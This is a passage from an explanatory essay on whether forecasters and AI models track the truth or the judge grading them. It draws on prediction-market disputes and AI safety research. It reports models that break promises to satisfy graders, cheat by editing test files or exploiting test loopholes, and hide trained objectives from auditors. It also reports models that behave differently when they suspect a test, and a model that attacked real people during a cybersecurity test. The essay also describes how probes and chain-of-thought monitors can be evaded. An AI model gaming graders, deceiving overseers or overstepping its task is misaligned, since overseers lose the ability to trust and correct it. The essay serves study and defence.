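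The same method works for honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but its programming task then turns out to be impossible without that tool. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and leaders who demand honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

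| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early checkpoint** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late checkpoint** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap rises from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The 9% is as informative as the 87%. The copies with the 9% rate kept their promise nine times out of ten even though they had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so someone who watched only those copies would have thought the model was honest.

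In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the late checkpoint first noted in its reasoning that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then noted that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model admitted that it couldn't do the task. It made the promise and used the tool anyway. In a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators, the gap was again small early in training and large late.

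### Checking the method on models with known aims

A method that always pointed to the grader would also have produced these results. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority each time. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points when choosing between one-line lists and loops.

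On three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, which started from a model that already favoured the grader and didn't instil the new aim very well. This is plausible, since training did move the gap towards users, but it means the sign of a gap is less reliable evidence than a change in it.

The other check used models that the researchers hadn't trained. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing unit tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On the list-building choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more readily than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned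 more openly about reward. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models seem to have learned something more general about satisfying a grader.

### What the grader gap leaves open

A large gap shows that a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, but not why. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. Either motive would produce the same behaviour as long as the grader had power over the model. The difference would appear only when the grader lost that power, which is when developers would most want to know the model's motive.

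A small gap is even harder to interpret, because the grader may have no influence on the model's behaviour, or the model may have failed to recall the documents during the task. Højmark and colleagues found that models could state a planted belief when asked and still not use it in a task, and they had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. With a new model, they couldn't be sure which explanation accounted for a gap of zero.

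The evidence for growth also comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the released o3 could have a smaller gap. But the study settles one question in the dispute over metagaming (reasoning about oversight from outside the story of the task), at least for these checkpoints, by showing that their concern with graders affects what they do as well as what they write in their notes.

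### A market after the fact is known

Nobody can plant beliefs in traders, but a similar test sometimes occurs in markets by accident. Once everyone knows that an event has happened, p = 1 and the formula reduces to m = a, so any doubt still reflected in the price is about the ruling.

This happened with the contract on bitcoin sales by Strategy, formerly called MicroStrategy. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by June 30, 2026?* reproduces the rules from another contract in the same series. Under those rules, the contract would resolve to "Yes" if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in the title. The main source would be "information from MSTR [the company's stock symbol] and on-chain data". The rules gave no deadline for that information to appear.

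The disputed contract had a deadline of May 31, 2026. On June 1, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31. According to Galaxy (2026), a financial company that trades in these markets, the price of "Yes" jumped from 10 cents to about 80. One trader bought around 700,000 shares at about 76 cents each, believing that the profit was free. At 1 p.m. Polymarket posted a clarification that included the sentence "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of "Yes" fell below 1 cent within seconds.

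The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) quoted 12 cents for "Yes" and 89 for "No" when UMA's token holders had yet to vote on the question. The two accounts may describe different moments, but neither account's "Yes" price can be the probability that Strategy sold bitcoin in May, because the company had just announced that it did. The final ruling was "No".

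Those who defended the ruling argued that a market can't resolve on information that didn't exist at the deadline. On their reading, the contract required public confirmation by May 31, so the correct answer was "No" and traders who sold "Yes" shares were right. But everyone knew by June 1 that no confirmation had come in time. The true answer was therefore known on either reading, and the 12-cent price was the probability of a "Yes" ruling. The readings differ only on whether that ruling would have been correct.

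The wording favours the first reading, since it refers to when the company sells, not when anyone confirms the sale. Galaxy agrees, though it held "Yes" shares. The sale itself was not in question, since contracts in the same series with deadlines of June 30 and December 31 resolved to "Yes" without a dispute.

A case like this shows what traders were predicting after the filing, but much less about what they were predicting in the weeks before. A price of 10 cents then could have meant that traders saw a 10% chance of a sale and trusted the resolver to accept it, or that they saw a 50% chance of a sale and a 20% chance that the resolver would accept it.

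### The same event on two platforms

Another way to vary the judge is to compare platforms. If Polymarket and Kalshi both list a question, different resolvers judge the same event, so a price difference might reflect what traders think of the resolvers.

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, collected 102,275 events from ten platforms between 2018 and 2025. They used language models to find contracts with equivalent or overlapping conditions, and checked samples by hand. About 6% of the events had a match on another platform. Even in the most actively traded matches, prices typically stayed 2–4% apart after allowing for trading costs.

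They attribute these gaps mainly to frictions, meaning obstacles that stop traders from closing them. Suppose "Yes" costs 60 cents on one platform and "No" costs 37 cents on another. A trader who buys both pays 97 cents and receives a dollar whatever happens, for a profit of about 3%. But neither platform recognises the other's contracts, so the two positions don't cancel out and the 97 cents is tied up until both contracts pay out. If that takes a year, 3% isn't much. Legal restrictions also keep some traders off one platform or the other. Frictions like these can keep prices apart even if all traders agree about the event and trust both resolvers.

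A gap alone therefore doesn't prove that traders are predicting the resolver. It doesn't prove that they aren't, either, because Gebele and Matthes assume that every contract resolves according to its stated rules. But the trader in the example would lose both bets if the platform that sold the "Yes" share ruled "No" and the other ruled "Yes". Some of what looks like unclaimed profit may be payment for that risk, even if a trader thinks the profit is free, as the buyer of the 700,000 Strategy shares did.

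How the price gap changes over time might distinguish the two explanations. If an event has a 60% probability, a contract that pays $1 if it happens is worth 60 cents on a platform that always rules correctly. It is worth 57 cents on a platform that misses 5% of the events that happen but never rules that an event happened when it didn't. As the event becomes certain, these prices rise to 100 and 95 cents, so the gap widens from 3 cents to 5. A gap that exists only because money is tied up should shrink as the payout approaches.

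Contracts compared across platforms also have to be about the same fact. For New York's highest temperature, Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport. In the 2024 presidential election, Polymarket's contract depended on media calls and Kalshi's on the inauguration. Traders who price such contracts differently may be forecasting two different facts correctly.

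### Why consistent answers aren't enough

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr suggested testing models by looking for answers that can't all be right. This doesn't require a second judge or a known outcome. A forecaster who gives a bill a 60% chance of passing by June but a 50% chance of passing by December has made a mistake, whatever happens to the bill. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, made errors of this kind, for example when forecasting sports records.

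In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and other colleagues later measured such errors by the profit a trader could make from them. A trader could sell the June contract to the forecaster in the example for 60 cents and buy the December one from it for 50. If the bill passes by June, the two payouts cancel out. If it passes later or never, the trader owes nothing on the June contract. The profit is at least 10 cents in every case. More consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved.

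These checks can expose some forecasters who predict the judge. Suppose the judge rules separately on a claim and on its negation, with the same a and b each time. A forecaster of the verdicts then reports two numbers that add up to

[ap + b(1 − p)] + [a(1 − p) + bp] = a + b.

For the lenient judge with a = 0.95 and b = 0.20, the sum is 1.15. The claim with a true probability of 0.30 gets 0.425 and its negation gets 0.725, which can't both be right. The excess over 1 shows that the judge tends to say yes.

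But if a = 0.90 and b = 0.10, the reports are 0.34 and 0.66, which add up to 1 but are still wrong. More generally, if a judge's verdicts never contradict one another, they describe a possible world, though not necessarily the real one. The probabilities of those verdicts then obey the laws of probability, so a predictor who reports them passes every such check.

The Strategy contracts, for example, were ruled "No" for a sale by May 31 and "Yes" for a sale by June 30. Together, these rulings imply that the company first sold in June, which is consistent but contradicts the company's filing. A forecaster who had predicted both rulings would have passed a consistency check and had an excellent Brier score. The correlation that Paleka and colleagues found can't rule out that forecasters are predicting rulings, because Brier scores also depend on how the questions were resolved.

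Consistency checks are therefore useful for finding errors, but passing them is only weak evidence of honesty. In Christiano and colleagues' story, after a thief swapped the diamond for a glass copy, the person watching the vault would still give consistent but false answers: the diamond is there, nobody has stolen it, and the thing on the pedestal is not glass.

### Staging a deception

An experimenter could test a reporter in the vault by swapping the diamond for the copy and asking where the diamond is. A wrong answer would show that the reporter is a human simulator, but only because the experimenter knows the people watching are fooled. If they aren't fooled, both reporters give the same answer, and if the experimenter is fooled too, nobody knows which answer is right. A reporter that passes might still be simulating someone as well informed as the experimenter, as with the trusted operator's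 labels in the previous section.

Højmark and colleagues' method looks like a way around this, because measuring the gap doesn't require knowing the right answer. Developers could train one copy of a system on documents in which the people judging its answers have an extra sensor, and another on documents in which they don't. If the copies give different answers about the same diamond, at least one copy's answer depends on what the judges can see. The documents would have to contain no evidence about the diamond itself, because such evidence might change an honest reporter's answer too.

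The method would miss a simulator with a built-in judge, though. Training may have produced a fixed routine that works out what a typical person would conclude from the video, without representing who is grading or what they know. New beliefs about the graders would not change such a reporter's answers, so its gap would be zero, like a direct translator's. The experimenter could tell the two apart only by using a case in which they know that people are fooled.

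### When the model suspects a test

All these experiments on AI systems assume that the system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, which is getting harder to defend. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) point out in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models also often say that they recognise a test and speculate about its aim.

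A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to measure how often models act on it by having an investigator examine a model's internal activity during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the suspicion seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the model would have behaved without the suspicion. The objection is fair because suspicion might make a model more careful or less careful, and the 43% figure doesn't distinguish the two.

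Hsu and Arnesen compared how AI agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct aim of the test moved its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong aim moved them substantially in the other. The results depended on the model's idea of what the judge was looking for, so the experiment is a version of the change-the-judge test, although a model might also treat a stated aim as an instruction.

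When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour loses more value as evidence than its bad behaviour does. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model claims to think that nothing is real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test can't be defended as evidence in the same way, because an honest model and one that predicts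 the judge would both produce it.

Planting beliefs through training documents avoids part of this problem, since the prompt contains no suspicious claim about a grader. Højmark and colleagues searched their experiment transcripts and found no clear case of a model doubting what it had learned. They aren't sure this will hold for more capable models, which might notice that someone had planted the belief and hide the behaviour the experiment was meant to reveal.

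## Can a model's internal states show what it knows?

A model can change what it writes when its input contains signs that it is being tested, but its developers can still record the calculations that produce the text. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. These activations are the obvious place to look for any information that the model has but leaves out of its answers.

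The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations and answers one question about them. A typical probe gives each number a weight, adds everything up and turns the total into a probability:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + c).

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for a text x, θ is the list of weights, c is a constant, and σ is the same function that turned reward gaps into probabilities in RLHF. Researchers fit θ and c to texts they have labelled true or false, without changing the model. If the model represents truth in a simple enough way, the probe can detect it even when the model's output is false.

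A probe is a reporter too simple to simulate a person's reasoning, but the model may already represent what people believe, in which case the probe only has to read that representation. Since people supply the labels, their opinion fits the labels at least as well as the truth does. Overall accuracy barely helps to distinguish a probe for people's opinions from a probe for truth. Suppose people are wrong about 10 of 1,000 test statements, and the experimenter knows the right answers. A probe for people's opinions is still 99% accurate. It differs from a probe for truth only on those 10 statements, where it is always wrong and the probe for truth is always right.

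### Searching for truth without labels

One way to avoid copying people's mistakes is to use no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). The model reads both versions. From the activations of each "Yes" text the researchers subtract the average for all "Yes" texts, and they do the same for the "No" texts, because otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word. They then fit a probe that minimises the average of

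[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would achieve that without learning anything, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The probe's answer to the question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 for the first pair. The loss doesn't determine which group of answers means "yes", so Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation was more accurate.

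Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the true labels reached 83.7%. Starting prompts with several wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Such prompts didn't mislead most of the other models, so they couldn't provide the same test.

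### Why consistency does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve zero CCS loss by reporting any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, if h is 1 when the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is zero. The same proof applies if h is the judge's verdict, so a probe that reports the judge's opinion has zero loss for the same reason that a forecaster who predicts consistent rulings passes every consistency check.

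The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe might be unable to express them, or training might never find them. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which feature CCS finds in practice. They used film reviews, which a probe should sort into positive and negative, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

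Another version replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen view of the review as hers. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's view rather than the review's real sentiment. In a further experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text being tested, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed from the rest only in their random starting values, then gave the wrong answer she would give about companies while staying accurate on other topics.

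These probes may not have found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the film experiment might only check whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the last word of the prompt. Either way, it missed the truth, even though a probe trained on correct labels found it.

Later work tried to remove distracting features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that this is necessary because CCS subtracts the averages, which removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Better removal of distracting features could deal with bananas and sheds, but it is much less clear that it could deal with Alice, because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and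 Herrmann, 2023) reached a similar conclusion about consistency conditions in general. It also found that both CCS and a method based on labels failed to generalise in basic ways.

Burns suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, in which case people could list them and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

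### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

To test probes properly, researchers needed models that give wrong answers while still representing the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 of them for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training each of eight models separately on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition problems, for example, a model that sees Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

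Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the model's output, so a probe that learns either one fits the labels. In Bob's prompts, the two can differ. Probes on the model's middle layers usually kept giving the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer instead. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as it did at the best layer, which requires no labels for Bob's prompts.

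Each probe's score is the chance that it rates a random true item above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On this measure, the best type of probe closed 89% of the gap between Bob's wrong answers and the model's best knowledge.

The harder test is closer to the problem of latent knowledge. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, which closes about 75% of the gap, while CCS closed 54%. When CCS was trained on all the questions, including hard ones that people might be unable to label, it closed only 15%, although the reason for doing without labels was to learn from such questions.

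They also tried a detector that flags prompts on which the model's activations look unlike those for Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average score of up to 0.95. The detector doesn't give the right answer, but it could be useful to a developer who only needs to know when to distrust an output.

These results show that a model can be trained to give wrong answers and still carry the right ones in a form that a simple probe can read. They are weaker evidence about fallible judges, because Alice's labels were always correct, so a probe for the truth and a probe for what Alice would say would have scored the same. Mallen and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training probes on Bob's labels and testing them on Alice's prompts. The probes didn't track the model's output, which was now correct. This is what one would expect if they had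 found a representation of Bob's mistakes. Probes trained on labels from a judge like Bob may therefore learn the judge's mistakes instead of the truth.

### Sensors that can be faked

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the diamond story into a test bed of short Python programs. Each program creates a vault with a diamond in it, and then a protector and a robber each run some code. Three sensors report the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector overwrites the shine reading and the description, and the robber then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, so all three sensors still indicate a diamond after it is gone.

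Roger and colleagues trained a model to predict the sensors. They had a trusted set of simple programs, in which the sensors were always right, and a larger untrusted set, in which 10% of the training cases were successful fakes and 40% were real diamonds with positive readings. The task was to score the real diamonds above the fakes without true labels for the untrusted set. A probe trained on the trusted set could learn either "the diamond is there" or "all the sensors report a diamond", because both fit that set equally well.

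One of the more successful techniques used failed attempts to fake the sensor readings. If two sensors report a diamond and the third doesn't, somebody has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish such cases from trusted ones, then used it to look for signs of interference when all the sensors agreed.

On the vault programs, this technique and three others clearly beat simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. On stories about an AI that has to meet a profit target and may deceive its auditor, the technique again did best but was far from perfect. Simply training a probe on the trusted stories sometimes produced one that rated faked success above real success.

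No technique helped much with the most realistic task, telling whether a function that passes its tests is correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. Roger and colleagues suspect this is partly because the task lacks failed attempts to fake success that leave strong evidence. The techniques' success on other tasks may therefore depend on having several sensors that can fail separately, which a single human verdict doesn't provide. Also, none of the fakes came from a system that was trying to avoid detection.

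### Lies that a model has learned

A probe that shows what a model believes could also serve as a lie detector, but testing one requires a model that believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* (2026) that many earlier test models don't verifiably meet this condition, so a detector's success or failure on them is hard to interpret. They built 13 reasoning models whose chain of thought revealed the hidden belief, and checked that the belief carried over to new tasks.

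Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors: two probes, a classifier that uses the probabilities the model gives to its words, and an AI judge that reads the chain of thought. On 31 models that lied because of something in the prompt, all four worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to lie, both probes and the classifier did much worse. The AI judge still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 averaged over lies and honest answers, where guessing gives 0.5. This figure is partly an artefact, because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible in the chain of thought. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

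The drop may occur because a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie leaves traces of that reason in the activations, and a probe might detect those traces instead of the lie. Training can produce a lie without any such prompt. The probes' good results on prompted lies are therefore weak evidence that they would work on a reporter that training has made dishonest.

### A model trained to please its reward model

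Researchers can also search a model's internals for an aim instead of a fact. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes a model trained to predict its judge. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the mistakes. It also began to exploit the other five, and new ones it had only just read about in a prompt, so it had learned more than a list of habits. During the same training, they taught it to hide all this when questioned.

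Four teams who knew none of this had about three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

| | Access | How the team found the answer | Time elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team 1** | Internals and training data | An internal feature linked to reward-model biases | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
| **Team 2** | Internals and training data | Odd behaviour, then a feature of the same kind | 11 hours | 31 |
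| **Team 3** | Training data and the model's outputs | Got the model to mention reward models, then searched the data | 6 hours | 10 |
| **Team 4** | Conversations only | Did not find it | Over 14 hours | Over 70 |

The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. A member of Team 1 entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and found the invented documents through one of the features it activated.

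Anthropic compares judging a model by its behaviour alone to King Lear judging his daughters by their flattery. Team 4's failure fits the comparison, but the game is weaker evidence for looking inside a model than the table suggests. All three successful teams solved it by finding the documents, which contained the answer but made up only 0.01% of one set of training data. Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced the sparse autoencoder in the fastest solution, although not in every case they tried. If a model learns to please its grader through ordinary rewards, its training data may contain no document that describes what it has learned.

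Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. After they trained it to resist questioning, it almost never confessed, even to methods that had sometimes worked on the original. They then examined it with a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. One feature was active when the model cited a country's population for no reason, added needless decimal places or recommended a film. These habits have little in common except that reward models supposedly rate them highly, and the same feature was active on the documents about reward models.

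The same feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They didn't run a second game, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have noticed it. More models are now available for such tests. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 14 hidden behaviours, and Anthropic has released the benchmark's 56 models, all trained not to disclose their hidden behaviour.

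### Asking about activations in words

A probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. These oracles are very close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. In one demonstration, researchers had trained a model to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without using it. An oracle given the model's activations identified both the game's aim and the word, "tree". Training on more varied tasks made the oracles better at answering unfamiliar kinds of question.

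However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might answer correctly by using the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading, and then answering from that text. Such an oracle is a kind of human simulator, since people could have worked out its answers by reading the text themselves. The Taboo example could have the same problem, because any reader could guess "tree" from good enough hints. A convincing test needs a fact that the activations contain but the text doesn't reveal, and the experimenter has to know that fact from another source.

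Anthropic has already tried activation oracles, along with other ways of reading a model's internals, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the oracles' answers aren't reliable, they can suggest where to look, provided that somebody then checks them by other means.

### Awareness of the grader

When alignment training reduced o3's written reasoning about graders, researchers couldn't tell whether the model had stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them. Anthropic has since found both written and unwritten reasoning about graders in Claude Opus 4.8, a predecessor of Opus 5.5. It examined the model's internal activity in a sample of reinforcement learning episodes from its training. In about 5% of the episodes, the activity indicated that the model was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading. Anthropic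 concluded that reading the chain of thought may no longer be enough to monitor its most advanced models.

The finding is strong evidence that a model can have such awareness without writing it down, but the 5% is hard to interpret. A monitor is a fallible judge, so the formula from the first section applies to it. If a monitor catches 70% of the episodes with hidden awareness and raises a false alarm in 4% of the others, it will flag 5% of episodes when the true share is only 1.5%. If it catches 30% and raises a false alarm in 1%, the true share is about 14%. To measure these error rates, researchers would need episodes in which they already knew whether the model had hidden awareness. Even a high figure wouldn't show that the awareness changed the model's behavior, which the grader gap does measure.

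### Signs that come before cheating

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, June 2026), or PRIME, followed the same kind of knowledge as it developed. The researchers rewarded models for passing programming tests that had three known loopholes. One was to return an object that counts as equal to everything, so it always matches the right answer. The researchers used a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to check whether a program really worked.

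At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model the same pairs of problems and solutions. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and what loophole, if any, explained the difference. Two other AI models scored its replies. The researchers also built simple probes that predicted these scores from the model's activations just before it replied. The table shows the training step at which each ability passed a fixed threshold in the main experiment.

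| | Visible in activations | Visible in replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Judging whether a solution is correct** | 22 | 27 |
| **Predicting what the grader accepts** | 43 | 47 |
| **Explaining how to exploit the difference** | 96 | 103 |

Sustained cheating began only around step 164. The replies also helped predict how much cheating would follow. Some checkpoints cheated less than 5% of the time but did well on all three questions, and 20 steps later they cheated 37% of the time. Others already cheated 15–30% of the time but did badly on the questions, and they later cheated only 25% of the time.

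The model's reasoning about its own cheating also changed. At step 40 it defended 82% of a fixed set of cheating solutions as correct, but by step 200 it defended only 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. A perfectly honest reporter attached to the step-40 model would have called many of these solutions correct, because the model apparently thought they were. Accurately reading a model's beliefs therefore exposes wrong solutions only if the model has recognized that they are wrong.

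To find out whether the knowledge disappears once cheating is no longer rewarded, Beigi and colleagues switched a cheating model to the complete tests. Its rate of cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its replies to the three questions hardly changed. The switch had not removed what the model had learned about the loopholes, since it was cheating regularly again 22 steps after they returned, compared with 164 steps the first time.

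The score is promising as an early warning, but it measures an ability, and a model can know how to cheat without doing so. After the switch, a monitor based on the score would have kept flagging a model that cheated only 3% of the time. There is some evidence that the ability helps cause cheating. When Beigi and colleagues removed from the activations the three directions they had found, cheating fell by 26 percentage points and general coding accuracy barely changed. But ordinary failures also rose, and they don't present the removal as a fix without drawbacks.

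The activation probes learned to predict how two AI judges would score the model's own statements, so strictly speaking they show only what the model is about to say when asked. That was good enough here because the complete tests independently checked each program, but nobody has a complete set of tests in the vault example. If such a probe were part of the reward, the model might also learn to evade it.

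### What takes the place of a probe in a market

Nobody can record a trader's activations, so we can only judge whether a trader is predicting the event or the ruling from the trader's written reasons and market positions. Written reasons resemble a chain of thought. If the two forecasters in the earlier example, who put the chance of a "major" cyberattack at 26% and 14%, each wrote a sentence about how the resolver would treat a borderline incident, readers could see that they disagree only about the resolver. Tournament forecasters have little to lose by writing that sentence. A trader with money at stake may prefer to keep the reasoning private, or to publish a misleading version that moves the price.

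Positions are harder to fake because they cost money, and on a blockchain anyone can see them. But a position in one contract shows what the trader expects it to pay, which depends on the ruling, so it has the same weakness as a probe trained on a judge's labels. Positions in two contracts can reveal more. If a trader bought "No" on the May contract and "Yes" on the June contract after Strategy disclosed its late-May sale of bitcoin, the May bet was clearly about how voters would treat the late disclosure, not about whether the sale had happened. A trader can still hide such a pair by splitting it between two anonymous wallets.

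## How far does a better judge help?

When nobody can tell whether a predictor is following the truth or the judge, the natural response is to bring the two closer together. By the formula from the first section, the best report misses the truth by

m − p = b(1 − p) − (1 − a)p.

For a claim with p = 0.30 and a judge with a = 0.95 and b = 0.20, the gap between the forecaster's report and p is 0.14 − 0.015 = 0.125. If the judge made both kinds of error half as often, the gap would halve and the forecaster would report about 0.36 instead of 0.425. The forecaster's error therefore shrinks in proportion to the judge's error rates when both fall by the same factor. Models that write answers may not improve in the same way, because training steers them towards whatever errors the judge still makes.

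### Better questions

The easiest way to reduce bad rulings is to ask a clearer question. In 2016, two people bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal products for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it wasn't clear what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant". According to Gil, an arbiter ruled on the bet and was still uncertain about the ruling afterwards. Metaculus advises question writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source and a fallback in case it disappears, and work through edge cases in advance. In 2021, Polymarket paid bounties of hundreds of dollars to people who found flaws in its rules.

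Precise wording makes a ruling easier to predict, but the ruling can still be wrong. The contract on a North Korean missile launch required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. Anyone who knew that the department treats such details as secret could have predicted the mistaken ruling of "no". Gil concludes that a looser question can be better if a trusted arbiter will rule by its intended meaning.

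The economist Robin Hanson describes a similar choice in *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*. Questions about the result of one particular experiment give bettors the most protection against a corrupt judge. A vaguer question like "do grapes cure cancer" gives them less protection but is closer to what most people want to know. One compromise is to ask several precise questions that each bear on the vague one, although this divides bettors' attention.

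Clarifications help most before anyone knows the answer. If Polymarket had explained before the May deadline that a bitcoin sale by Strategy would count only if it was also disclosed by then, traders could have included the chance of a late disclosure in their forecasts. By June 1 the sale was public, so the clarification worked more like a ruling. A platform that finds a flaw in an open question can instead stop taking forecasts on it, score the existing ones by the old rules, and open a corrected version.

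### Appeals that cost voters money

Someone still has to apply the rules, and in UMA's token vote a majority that rules wrongly loses nothing. Liu and colleagues, who examined Polymarket's disputes, propose a system in which it would. Before a vote, the system estimates how much anyone could gain from a wrong ruling, based on the value of the open bets. Voters then commit money that they can lose, and the vote goes ahead only if

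total stake ≥ possible gain ÷ share of the vote needed to win.

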